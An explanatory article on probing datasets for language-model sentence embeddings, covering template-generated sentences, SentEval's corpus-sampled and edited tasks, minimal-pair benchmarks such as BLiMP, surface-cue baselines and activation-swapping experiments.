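# Template-generated and SentEval-style probing datasets: what controlled sentences reveal and how they mislead

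## What a probing dataset is and how its sentences are made

A probing dataset is a collection of labelled sentences that researchers use to find out what information a language model encodes about a sentence. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers called a sentence embedding. A small classifier, called the probe, is then trained to predict the label from the embedding alone. The label might be the tense of the main verb, the length of the sentence, or who did what to whom. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, researchers usually conclude that the embedding encodes the labelled property.

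The method was developed because nobody can look at a few thousand decimal numbers and see a past tense in them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to studies of word vectors in 2015 and credits several groups, some of them working on whole sentences, with giving it a more settled form between 2016 and 2018. Probing tasks are attractive because each one tests an embedding for one simple property. But the result is only as good as the sentences used, and much of the argument about probing datasets concerns what else, besides the property, differs between sentences with one label and sentences with the other.

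### From a sentence to a prediction

For the sentence "the professor helped the student" and the question "is the professor the helper?", the label is yes. The encoder, the model that produces the embedding, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Most current models do this in layers, each computing new vectors from those of the layer below, so the researcher has to pick a layer. The probe also needs one vector for the whole sentence. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, defines two ways to get it, keeping the last token's vector or averaging the vectors of all the tokens. Either way the vector is long, with between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers per text in the models that Tsatsos (2026) probed in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

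The simplest common probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get a score. Suppose the embedding has only three numbers, 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5, and the probe has weights 1.5, −0.4 and 2.0 and constant −0.7. The score is 0.3 + 0.4 + 1.0 − 0.7 = 1.0. Logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Here the probability is 0.73, so the prediction is yes. Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, but leaves the language model unchanged.

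A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training sentences without learning a pattern that holds for other sentences. Researchers therefore score it on a test set of sentences not used in training, and often keep a separate validation set for decisions such as which layer to use.

The score also needs to be compared with the chance level, the score from guessing, which is 50% with two equally common labels and about 17% with six. If 80% of the sentences had the label yes, a classifier could score 80% by ignoring the sentence and always answering yes, which is a good reason to balance the classes. Belinkov uses an invented score of 87.8 to make the general point that nobody can tell whether a score is high or low without something to compare it with.

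### What a good score shows, and what else could explain it

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, state the standard inference for tense: if the classifier succeeds, the encoder is "storing readable tense information" in its embeddings. But the score depends on more than the encoder. Belinkov writes the measured performance as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f is the model, D_O is the data the model was trained on, and D_P is the probing dataset. Replacing D_P with another set of sentences about the same property can change the score even if the model stays the same. The researcher wants to learn about a task, such as telling who helps whom in English, but tests the probe on a finite list of sentences that may represent the task poorly.

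The main rival explanation is that the probe found a surface cue, meaning a visible regularity such as a word, a length or a position that predicts the label without the property under test. Braun warns that a probe trained to separate two sets of texts will use anything that separates them, because training rewards correct labels however the probe gets them. The probe receives only the embedding and never the text, but a cue in the text can survive into the embedding. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, describes the rival reading as a chain in which the vector encodes the prompt and the prompt encodes the answer. In such a case, the probe has found something real in the vector, but the researcher has misidentified it.

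Even with no cue in the data, high accuracy shows only that a probe can decode the property. It does not establish that the model uses it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They also distinguish a property that the vector encodes from one that a sufficiently flexible probe can compute from other information in the vector.

### Three ways to make the sentences

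A template is a sentence frame with slots, such as "the NOUN VERB the NOUN", which a program fills from word lists. Ten nouns and ten verbs, with no noun used twice in a sentence, give 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 sentences, and a passive version of the frame brings the total to 1,800. The program can label the sentences automatically, because the frame fixes who does what to whom. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) presents a generator that produces such sentences to a user's specifications. The maker of a template controls everything in it, but any accidental regularity in the frame recurs in every sentence it produces.

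Corpus sampling takes sentences from text that people have written. For the professor question, a researcher could search a large collection of books for sentences containing both "professor" and "help", have a parser (a program that works out grammatical structure) or a human reader decide who helps whom, and keep equal numbers of each answer. The two classes can still differ in other ways. If the professors in those books mostly help students and mostly get help from colleagues, the word "colleague" predicts the label. The researcher can add conditions, such as giving both classes the same spread of sentence lengths, but only for regularities that somebody has thought of, and each condition leaves fewer sentences to use.

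Edited sentences are corpus sentences that a program has changed by rule to create the second class. In some of the SentEval tasks of Conneau and colleagues, the program swaps two neighbouring words, replaces a noun or verb, or exchanges two clauses, and the probe must distinguish altered sentences from intact ones. The program records which sentences it altered, so nobody has to label them by hand. But an alteration sometimes produces a good sentence, which is still labelled as altered even though it reads normally. Edits can also introduce clues to the label. For example, swapping neighbouring words tends to create word pairs that hardly ever occur in English, which a simple count of word pairs could detect.

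A minimal pair is two sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and one not, such as "the professors help the student" and "the professors helps the student". The two sentences have the same length and topic, and nearly the same vocabulary. Researchers often use such pairs without a probe, by checking which sentence the model gives a higher probability. *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?* (2022) describes a version for models that predict hidden words. Researchers hide each word in turn, add up the probabilities the model gives to the hidden words, and check whether the acceptable sentence has the higher total. This method avoids the risk of a trained classifier learning quirks of the dataset. However, it doesn't show what the model's sentence embedding contains, only which sentence the model gives a higher probability.

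### Is the professor the helper?

Professors recur in this field's example sentences. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) proposed asking whether a professor had recommended somebody, and the 2018 paper on the generator has a professor helping a student. A small version of the task shows how surface cues enter a dataset and why they are hard to remove.

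A probing dataset might label "The professor helped the student" yes and "The professor was helped by the student" no. A probe trained on many such pairs, with the other words varied, can score 100% by detecting the word "by", without using any information about who helped whom.

The obvious fix is to add the reversed sentences "the student helped the professor" (no) and "the student was helped by the professor" (yes). Now "by" occurs once with each label, and so does a professor in first position. The rules "no 'by' means yes" and "professor first means yes" therefore each get only two of the four sentences right. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) generalize this balance in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a proper test of language understanding, no single word should shift the odds of the label, so with two labels the probability of yes given any one word should be exactly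 0.5.

The four sentences meet that requirement, but a probe can still score 100% on them without identifying who helped whom. It can predict yes when exactly one of two cues is present, either a professor in first position or the word "by". A linear probe with only these two cues as inputs could not do this. It would need a positive score for each cue alone and a negative score for both together and for neither, and no choice of two weights and a constant satisfies all four conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can do it. A linear probe may also do it if the encoder has already combined the cues in the embedding, so using a simple probe does not rule out this shortcut.

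Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, make the same point with four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with each label, but a model can still get every phrase right by memorising the four word pairs. That model then gets "not very good" wrong because the phrase contains "very good". One could also balance the pairs, and then triples, but Schwartz and Stanovsky show that once every combination of words is equally common with every label, nothing is left to learn, including the property itself. Balancing therefore has to stop before that point, which leaves some combination of words that still predicts the label.

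A sentence structure that the probe was not trained on can expose the shortcut. The generator paper gives the example "the student that the professor helped was sleeping", where "professor" names the helper but neither comes first nor follows "by". The table applies the three rules to the four balanced sentences and then to four sentences with relative clauses.

| Sentence | Label | No "by" means yes | Professor first means yes | Exactly one cue means yes |
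|---|---|---|---|---|
| the professor helped the student | yes | right | right | right |
| the professor was helped by the student | no | right | wrong | right |
| the student helped the professor | no | wrong | right | right |
| the student was helped by the professor | yes | wrong | wrong | right |
| the student that the professor helped was sleeping | yes | right | wrong | wrong |
| the professor that the student helped was sleeping | no | wrong | wrong | wrong |
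| the professor that liked the student helped the lawyer | yes | right | right | right |
| the student that liked the professor helped the lawyer | no | wrong | right | right |

The combined rule is perfect on the first four sentences and drops to chance on the last four. This drop appears only if the new structures are kept out of training. Otherwise, the probe can learn another cue for each one. Ettinger and colleagues warn that a classifier can succeed this way, through a union of superficial cues across structures. They withheld certain combinations of noun and verb from training, which stops the probe from memorising strings of words. But a rule based on word order and "by" works just as well on unseen combinations, so a test needs an unfamiliar structure to break it.

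### Surface baselines

Nobody can list every possible cue by hand, so researchers also train simple systems that use only surface cues. The score of such a surface baseline shows how well these cues alone predict the labels. The simplest baseline uses only sentence length. A bag of words records how often each word occurs and ignores word order. In its textbook form, TF-IDF multiplies a word's count in the sentence by log(N/d), where N is the number of sentences and d is the number that contain the word. Among the four balanced sentences, "the" occurs in all four and gets the weight log(4/4) = 0, while "by" occurs in two and gets log(4/2), about 0.69. Tsatsos points out that a logistic regression trained on these numbers differs from the probe only in its input, which consists of word counts and not of the model's activations.

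In the professor example a bag of words cannot beat chance. "The professor helped the student" and "the student helped the professor" contain the same words and have opposite labels, and every other sentence in the table has a partner of the same kind. The same goes for averages of fixed word vectors, where each word has one vector whatever its surroundings. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that such averages lose the way an expression is put together. Ettinger and colleagues turn this weakness into an alarm: if averaged word vectors score above chance on a task that requires word order, the dataset has a leak and needs repair. (Averaging the token vectors of a modern language model is another matter, because each of those vectors already reflects the words around it.)

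An n-gram model also counts runs of neighbouring words, usually pairs, so it recovers some of the lost word order. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives "not bad" as an example of meaning that a bag of words misses, but a model that counts pairs can store it. On the four balanced professor sentences, word pairs are enough for a perfect score, since "professor helped" and "student was" occur only with yes, and "student helped" and "professor was" only with no. On the four relative-clause sentences, the same pairs give two right answers and two wrong ones. They fail on different sentences from the combined rule. For example, they get "the professor that liked the student helped the lawyer" wrong because "student helped" points to no. A baseline that scores at chance therefore rules out only the cues it can represent. Kazei compares the probe with the strongest of several text-based baselines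 and counts only the probe's margin over that baseline as evidence about the model.

Gardner and colleagues check each word separately. If a word occurs in n sentences and a share p of them has the label yes, they compute z = (p − 0.5)/√(0.25/n), which measures how surprising that share would be if the word were uninformative. A word with 60% yes labels in 100 sentences has z = 2, and one with 52% in 10,000 sentences has z = 4. The smaller imbalance is therefore stronger evidence of an artefact, a cue that comes from how the data were made. Collecting more sentences by the same biased procedure does not remove the imbalance.

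A cue can inflate a probe's score even when it appears in only some of the sentences. If a cue gives away the answer in 60% of the sentences and the probe guesses between two labels on the rest, the probe scores 60% + 20% = 80%, which looks like good but imperfect knowledge of the property. If a surface baseline also reached 80%, the probe's score would not be evidence of anything beyond the cue, though the match would not prove that the probe relied on it. Surface baselines also reveal little about whether a probe has memorised its training data, so researchers test for that using control tasks with arbitrary labels.

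## The case for generating sentences from templates

*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) tested whether sentence embeddings encode word order. It took 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia and picked two random words from each. A probe received the vectors for the sentence and both words, and had to predict which word came first. Each sentence supplied one example with the words in their true order and one with them flipped, so guessing would score 50%. One of the encoders averaged the vectors of the words, which gives "the cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse chased the cat" the same embedding. The probe should therefore have scored 50% with this encoder, but it scored 70%.

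To find the source of the extra 20 points, Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and trained the probe on the two word vectors alone. The averaging encoder's score fell by only about three points, so nearly all of its success came from the tendency of some English words to appear before others. Given "although" and "nevertheless", a probe can guess the order without any information about the sentence. Balancing the labels had not prevented this, because the cue was which word filled which slot. When the researchers shuffled the words of every sentence at random, which removes this tendency, the averaging encoder's score dropped to chance.

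In contrast, an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word while updating a running vector, scored 91% at best. It lost far more without the sentence vector, and it did nearly as well on shuffled sentences as on real ones. So the task could detect word order in an embedding, but its real floor was close to 67%, not 50%.

A companion task, which asked whether a given word occurs in the sentence, also needed fixing. The researchers first drew the absent words at random from the whole corpus, and the probe tended to memorise which words were usually present and which were usually absent. They then used only absent words that served as present words elsewhere in the data. In both tasks, someone had to notice the leak before it could be fixed. Advocates of templates prefer to build sentences that avoid such patterns from the start.

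### What ordinary text leaves out

Ettinger and colleagues took the 70% as a reason to stop drawing test sentences from ordinary text. They wanted to know whether an embedding reflects the meaning of a particular sentence, even when that meaning is unusual, as in a mouse chasing a cat. In their extreme example, a turquoise giraffe recites a sonnet but does not forgive a flight attendant. English speakers can tell who recited the sonnet and who was not forgiven, even though they have never seen the sentence before.

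Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, make the same complaint about tests of semantic role, the part each participant plays in an event. The agent acts, and the patient is acted upon. In "the ball was kicked by the boy", common sense is enough to identify the boy as the agent, so a probe could succeed on many ordinary sentences like this without any grammatical information. Their own test sentences are reversible, meaning that "the chef was pushed by the painter" is as plausible as "the painter was pushed by the chef".

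The sentences needed to answer a particular question are also scarce. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, wanted sentences such as "the farmer near the parents smiles", where the verb must agree with "farmer" even though a plural noun comes right before it. Finding these in a corpus takes a parser, and parsers make more mistakes on more complicated constructions. Collections with hand-checked parses avoid those mistakes but may contain too few examples. Because difficult sentences are rare, a model's errors on them may not show in its average score on ordinary text. Marvin and Linzen cite a comparison by Ke Tran and colleagues in which one language model predicted ordinary text slightly better than another but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement sentences.

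Experimental psychologists have long dealt with these problems by writing their own stimuli. To find out what makes a reader slow down, or which brain region responds to a change of agent, they vary one feature of a sentence and keep the rest the same. Ettinger and colleagues modelled their 2016 proposal on neuroscience studies that train classifiers to read sentence meaning from brain activity. Marvin and Linzen took many of their test cases from experiments on human readers, and Denning and colleagues adapted sentences from a brain-scanning study.

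The 2016 proposal also cites superficial cues to the answer in SICK, a widely used set of sentence pairs in which a system must decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. Checking for a negation identifies 86.4% of the contradictions. But SICK's makers derived many of its sentences from others by fixed transformations, so this example is evidence against careless construction as much as against natural text.

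Programs can generate odd sentences, but Ettinger and colleagues argue that combining word meanings doesn't depend on plausibility, since readers can work out what "blue giraffes interrogate the apple" means. They even consider oddness an advantage, because an encoder is unlikely to have seen an odd phrase in training and stored it. Their argument assumes that an encoder should handle odd sentences as well as ordinary ones. It fits a test of what an encoder can do in principle better than a test of what it does with normal text.

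### From an event to a sentence

Ettinger and colleagues first tried the method on a small set of active and passive sentences containing the word "school". They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 sentences to predict whether the school was the agent or the patient, then tested it on 500. Two encoders that average word vectors scored 48% and 49%. Skip-Thought, an encoder trained to predict the sentences before and after its input, scored 91%. The researchers pointed out that fairly simple rules about word order could solve a task like this. The professor example, with its "by", has the same weakness.

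Their 2018 generator was meant to remove that weakness. It starts from an event representation instead of a string of words. The representation records the verb, its agent and patient, and grammatical settings such as tense, voice (active or passive) and polarity (affirmed or negated). For "the student who is sleeping was not helped by the professor", the representation contains a helping event with the professor as agent and the student as patient, set to past, passive and negated, plus a sleeping event attached to the student.

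A user needs to specify only part of an event, for instance that a professor is the agent of "help". The program inserts this fragment into empty event templates, which differ in whether their verbs take an object and whether a noun has a relative clause. The fragment can go into the main clause or the relative clause. The program then fills the remaining slots by running through the available nouns, verbs and grammatical settings. A user can also prohibit a fragment, for example to get sentences that contain "professor" and "help" but in which the professor is not the helper.

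The last step, realisation, turns the completed event into words. Fixed grammar rules put the parts in order, and a dictionary of word forms supplies endings, so each event yields exactly one sentence. The researchers read large samples to check that the sentences were grammatical.

The question the probe has to answer changes from item to item. In the semantic role task, it receives a noun, a verb and a sentence embedding, and predicts whether the noun is the verb's agent. In the negation task, it receives a verb and the embedding of a sentence with two verbs, one of them negated, and predicts whether the given verb is the negated one. For example, in "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", "help" is negated and "sleep" is affirmed. The adverbs keep "not" from always appearing right next to the verb it negates.

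Several controls guard the result:

- For semantic role, some pairings of noun and verb occur only in the test set.
- For negation, some adverbs occur only in the test set, so the probe cannot memorise the material between "not" and the verb.
- A bag-of-words encoder, which averages word vectors, should stay at chance on everything except word content.
- Random vectors replace the sentence embeddings in one run and the question words in another, and both runs should also end at chance.

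The design includes a test that replaces the sentence embeddings with random vectors. Adi and colleagues had run this test only after a suspicious result. All the random-vector runs did end at chance.

### What the scores showed

Each task had 4,000 training items and 1,000 test items, and the probe had one hidden layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50. The two-word content task asks whether a given noun and verb both occur in the sentence.

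| Encoder | Two-word content | Word order | Semantic role | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (averaged word vectors) | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| SDAE (trained to rebuild corrupted sentences) | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, reading forwards | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-Thought, reading both ways | 79.4 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent (trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another) | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

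Guessing on 1,000 items typically gives a score about 1.6 points above or below 50. The bag-of-words scores on semantic role and negation lie within that range, but the 55.0 on word order is about three times that distance from 50, so a small leak probably remained. Ettinger and colleagues think it remained because they asked only about noun-verb pairs, to match the semantic role task, and one order is slightly more common in such pairs. Even so, the leak had shrunk from 20 points in the Wikipedia test to 5.

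The clearest finding came from the semantic role task, where the best encoder reached only 63.7 and InferSent, which its makers had promoted as a universal encoder, was at chance. Missing word-order information can't alone explain the low scores, because every encoder except the bag of words scored above 86 on word order. Skip-Thought scored about 63, down from 91 on the 2016 pilot. The wider range of sentence structures is a likely reason, but the newer task also held out noun-verb pairings and required the probe to identify which words each question was about. Because all of these changed at once, we can't tell how much of the drop each one caused.

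Three of the four order-sensitive encoders scored above 96 on negation. But Ettinger and colleagues suspected that the encoders had linked "not" to the next verb, whatever came between, a rule about word order that doesn't require knowing what the negation applies to. The generated sentences couldn't test for this rule, because only adverbs stood between "not" and its verb. Using new adverbs in the test set doesn't help, and the bag-of-words check can't detect the rule either, since a bag of words doesn't record word order. The rule would fail on a sentence such as "the professor did not, while the student slept, help the lawyer", but the structural templates didn't allow a clause between "not" and its verb.

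The one weak score on negation fits the suspicion. The bidirectional version of Skip-Thought scored 74.7, and its backward pass reaches the verb before it reaches "not", so it cannot look ahead to the next verb. But each direction in that version also had half as many dimensions, which the researchers offer as an alternative explanation.

The researchers knowingly accepted other limits. The questions drew on only 14 nouns and verbs, because the probe had to learn from scratch how each word shows up in an embedding, so every word had to occur in training. All the nouns denoted people, so any noun could go with any verb without producing nonsense. No sentence had more than one relative clause. The researchers argued that the small vocabulary did little harm, since both tasks concern links between words rather than the words themselves. Marvin and Linzen's results cast some doubt on this, because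 they suggest that word choice can matter even when the rule under test is purely structural. On the simplest agreement sentences, such as "the author laughs", their LSTM averaged 94%, but its accuracy ranged from 100% for "is" and "are" down to 60% for "swims".

The encoders in the table are now of historical interest, but a more recent study found something similar about semantic role. Denning and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". In all four models, a sentence's embedding was usually closer to that of its reversal, "the author saved the lawyer", than to that of its passive form, "the author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning as the original. People tended to rate the passive form as more similar.

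Similarity across a whole embedding could miss information held in a small part of it, so the researchers also trained a classifier. Given the difference between two embeddings, it predicted whether the sentences had the same agent and patient or reversed ones. The researchers expected it to rely on noun order together with the word "by", so they wrote new sentences in twelve structures, such as "it was the woman that was given the milk by the man". They trained the classifier on ten structures and tested it on the other two. The results showed little evidence of role information in the hidden vectors of any model. In BERT, however, some attention heads, the components that control how much each word's vector draws on the others, did distinguish the two cases.

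The negative result calls for some caution because the classifier was linear. Suppose one number in the embedding were +1 for one assignment of roles and −1 for the other. Two sentences with the same roles would then differ by 0, and two with reversed roles would differ by +2 or −2, depending on which came first, so no single cut-off on the difference could separate the two kinds of pair.

### Minimal pairs made in bulk

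For the same reason, others generated minimal pairs and compared the probabilities a language model gives the two sentences, instead of training a probe. Marvin and Linzen wrote a small grammar for each construction. The simplest has word lists for a determiner ("the"), a subject (such as "author" or "pilot") and a verb (such as "laughs" or "smiles"). A program generates every combination and pairs each sentence with one that has the wrong verb form, such as "the author laugh". For constructions with two nouns, it generates all four combinations of singular and plural, so a model that always matches the verb to the nearest noun, or always chooses the singular, gets some of them wrong. Separate word lists for people and things prevent nonsensical sentences such as "the apple laughs".

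Marvin and Linzen's templates produced about 350,000 sentence pairs that test subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "himself", and words like "ever" that normally need a negation. As a baseline, they trained a model that counts runs of up to five words. It scored 79% on simple agreement but 50% when a phrase or clause separated subject and verb, so local word statistics didn't help there. Their LSTM scored only 57% across a prepositional phrase and 50% across a relative clause like the one in "the farmer that the parents love swims". People scored 85% on both.

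*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), short for Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, applies the method to far more of English grammar. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena that syntax textbooks commonly cover. Its vocabulary has over 3,000 entries, compared with fewer than 200 in the sets of Marvin and Linzen and of Ettinger and colleagues. Each entry includes notes on its grammar and meaning, so the program can choose a subject that suits the verb. The two sentences of a pair contain the same number of vocabulary entries and differ in at most one. Warstadt and colleagues say they had to generate the data because no other method gave them enough unacceptable sentences while isolating one contrast at a time.

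The researchers also had twenty English speakers judge five pairs from every set, and the majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time. They dropped two further sets that failed this check. BLiMP has since become a standard resource, and *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) uses its sentences to train and test probes for grammaticality. Critics note that a model using only word counts scores some way above chance, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) faults BLiMP's sentences for low structural variety and implausible content.

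### What cancels within a pair

Length, rare words and unlikely events lower a sentence's probability even when its grammar is correct. Warstadt and colleagues concede that their program sometimes generates implausible sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that this does no harm because the unacceptable sentence in each pair is equally implausible, so the difference in probability still reflects the grammar.

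Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turn this argument into a small model. A speaker has a message m with probability P(m), then puts it into words, making an error with a small probability ε. If there are K equally likely errors, the correct sentence has a probability of roughly (1 − ε) × P(m), and a particular sentence with one error has roughly (ε/K) × P(m). The ratio between them is about K/ε, which doesn't depend on P(m). If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the correct sentence is about 1,000 times as probable as the version with a particular error, whether the message is commonplace or absurd.

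The cancellation works only if both sentences express the same message. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "he went to the store herself" is not, but sentences about an unnamed man are so much more common than sentences about someone named Cordelia that a model could reasonably assign the second a higher probability. That would not show that the model lacks the grammatical distinction. Hu and colleagues found the same conflict in GPT-2, which gave "the moon emerge" a higher probability than "the moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

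They tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, though less strongly when their meanings differed more. They also compared English sentences without regard to pairing. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence then scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with corrections for length and word frequency. Within pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher score about 80% of the time, a modest improvement achieved without any such corrections.

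A template ensures that sentence pairs are built as specified, but the specification itself can contain a confound, as happened in Marvin and Linzen's data. To test words like "ever", they compared "no students have ever lived here" with the ungrammatical "most students have ever lived here". The two sentences also differ in how common their opening words are. An n-gram model, which counts runs of words, scored the grammatical sentence higher only 6% of the time, apparently because "most students" is more frequent than "no students". On a version with a relative clause, other accidental differences in frequency raised its accuracy to 60%. Marvin and Linzen acknowledged that these pairs were less well matched than their agreement pairs, and that other models' scores on them were hard to interpret.

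The end of a sentence can also affect the comparison. "Are numerous" is far more common than "is numerous", so a model may assign a higher probability to "the cats are numerous" without having predicted "are" after "the cats". Some researchers therefore compare only the probabilities of the critical word, given the same beginning. Warstadt and colleagues tried both this method and scoring whole sentences, and found broadly similar results, with differences on particular sets.

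The choice of verbs also limits what these tests can show. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) distinguish a model's ability to conjugate any verb correctly in a given sentence from its ability to conjugate the verbs it would be likely to produce there. They found that tests using the usual hand-picked verbs overstate how systematic models are, while models score up to 40% better on verbs to which they assign high probability in context. A good score on hand-picked verbs therefore doesn't directly measure either ability.

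### Aligned words and swapped activations

Researchers also use matched sentences to test whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode, a purpose the first makers of such sentences did not have in mind. They run the model on two sentences, copy some of its internal activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) provides 29 sets of sentence pairs for such experiments. In one set, the model should continue "the author near the senators" with "is" and "the authors near the senators" with "are". If copying certain activations from the second run into the first changes the prediction from "is" to "are", those activations carry the subject's number in a form the model uses.

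Such a swap makes sense only if the researcher knows which positions in the two sentences correspond. Unrelated corpus sentences have no natural correspondence, but all sentences from one template have the same regions in the same order. Words may still split into different numbers of tokens, so Arora and colleagues align the last token of each region. The template also keeps the rest of the sentence constant. If "senators" changed along with "author", the swap might transfer information about the wrong noun.

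They measure the effect with a log odds-ratio. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, and 0.2 and 0.6 afterwards. The odds were 8 to 1 for "is" and are now 3 to 1 for "are", so the measure is log(8 × 3), about 3.2. No effect would give 0. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, swapping only the component of the vector along the direction a linear probe had found gave an average of 3.42, compared with 0.01 for a randomly chosen direction. On these sentences, the directions the probes found do influence the model's predictions.

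Swapping requires two grammatical sentences that differ in one feature and require different continuations. BLiMP is large, but it would not have worked because one sentence in each of its pairs is ungrammatical. Arora and colleagues therefore started from SyntaxGym, an earlier set of hand-written grammar tests with fewer than 50 items per test, and turned its sentences into templates whose parts could be recombined. This gave them 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs for each task.

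An edited corpus sentence can also be aligned with its original if the edit replaces a single word with another single word. Templates make it easy to produce thousands of such pairs, and Marvin and Linzen's templates are still used for this. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which looks for the components of a model that carry out a given task, contrasts "the song the ministers admire" with "the songs the ministers admire", keeping every other token the same. It sums the model's probabilities over about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verbs, so the result no longer depends on a few hand-picked pairs.

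## The case for sampling and editing real sentences

The generator built by Ettinger and colleagues gave tight control over its sentences, but its questions drew on only 14 nouns and verbs. Conneau and colleagues wanted to keep some of that control while testing encoders on sentences that people had written. For their suite of ten probing tasks, they sampled sentences from books and balanced them on features that might reveal the label. In three of the tasks, a program also edits half of the sentences. Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018) report in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* that the suite soon became part of SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence embeddings. Researchers now usually call the ten tasks by that name.

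### What the makers required

The suite follows four criteria. First, the probe's only input must be a single sentence embedding. Adi and colleagues had also given their probe word vectors, which leaked part of the answer. Second, each task must allow a large training set, because some properties may be encoded in a way that only a classifier with hidden layers can detect. Third, the tasks must control for nuisance variables such as telltale words and sentence length. Fourth, and most important according to the suite's creators, the tasks should cover an interesting range of properties, from which words a sentence contains to whether it makes sense.

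All the sentences come from the Toronto Book Corpus and are 5 to 28 words long. The Stanford Parser supplied the parts of speech and the grammatical structure. Each task has 100,000 training sentences, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, many times more than in Ettinger and colleagues' tasks. Conneau and colleagues describe the classes as equal in size, but they report that always guessing the most common class scores 20.0% on a task with six classes and 17.9% on one with eight. Equal classes would give 16.7% and 12.5%.

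### The ten tasks

Two tasks concern the surface of the sentence. In **sentence length**, the probe sorts sentences into six bins by number of words. In **word content**, it identifies which of 1,000 words the sentence contains. These words rank between 2,000 and 3,000 by frequency in the corpus, and each sampled sentence contains exactly one of them.

Three tasks concern grammatical structure. In one, **bigram shift**, a program swaps two neighbouring words in half of the sentences, as in "What you are doing out there?" The probe must distinguish the altered sentences from the intact ones. The two classes are equal in size, but the dataset doesn't control for the odd word pairs that swaps create.

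**Tree depth** uses the parser's tree, which groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. The label, from 5 to 12, is the number of levels on the longest path from the top of the tree to a word. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so the makers sampled sentences to break this link. One of their examples, which begins "But right now, for the time being", has 22 tokens but a depth of 5, because it sets several short phrases side by side. The control worked, since a classifier given only sentence length scores 18.1%, against 17.9% for guessing.

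The **Top constituents** task is to identify the sequence of phrases at the highest level of a sentence. For example, "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared." consists of an adverb phrase, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. The 19 most common sequences each form a class, and a twentieth class holds all the others. The main control is that the classes are equal in size. A classifier that uses only sentence length scores 9.3%, somewhat above the 5% expected from guessing.

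The next three tasks concern the main clause. **Tense** asks whether its verb is past or present, while **subject number** and **object number** ask whether its subject and direct object are singular or plural. "The dogs chased the cat" would be labelled past, plural and singular. As a control, no target word occurs as a target in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. If "chased" is a main verb in the training set, it is never the main verb of a test sentence, so the probe can't improve its test score by memorising that "chased" is past.

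In **semantic odd man out**, the program replaces a random noun or verb in half of the sentences with another noun or verb. One edited sentence ends "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the book had "ploy". To avoid creating rare word pairs, the program picks replacements that form pairs with their neighbours about as common as the original pairs. No word serves as a replacement in more than one of the three sets.

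**Coordination inversion** uses sentences with two clauses joined by a word such as "but", and the program swaps the clauses in half of them. In "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one", for example, it moves the clause about feeling to the front and puts the clause about memories after "but". The dataset has balanced clause lengths, so a long first clause does not predict the label.

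In these last two tasks, no sentence appears in both its original and its edited form. Unlike the sentences in a minimal pair, an edited sentence and an intact one differ in topic, vocabulary and structure as well as in the edit. Those differences average out only over thousands of sentences.

### How high a score could go

Conneau and colleagues estimated the highest score one could reasonably expect on each task. They set it at 100% for sentence length and word content, since a patient reader could always find the answer.

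Five tasks take their labels from the parser, which makes mistakes. One of the researchers, who had linguistic training, checked 200 test sentences from each of these tasks and found that 84% to 88% were labeled correctly, depending on the task. The figure for tense was 85%, so a probe that always gave the true tense would score about 85%.

The three editing tasks have a different problem, because a random edit can produce a good sentence. One edit changed "cork" to "onion", giving "pulled out the large round onion", which the researchers concede is arguably no odder than the original. The clauses about memories also read well enough in either order.

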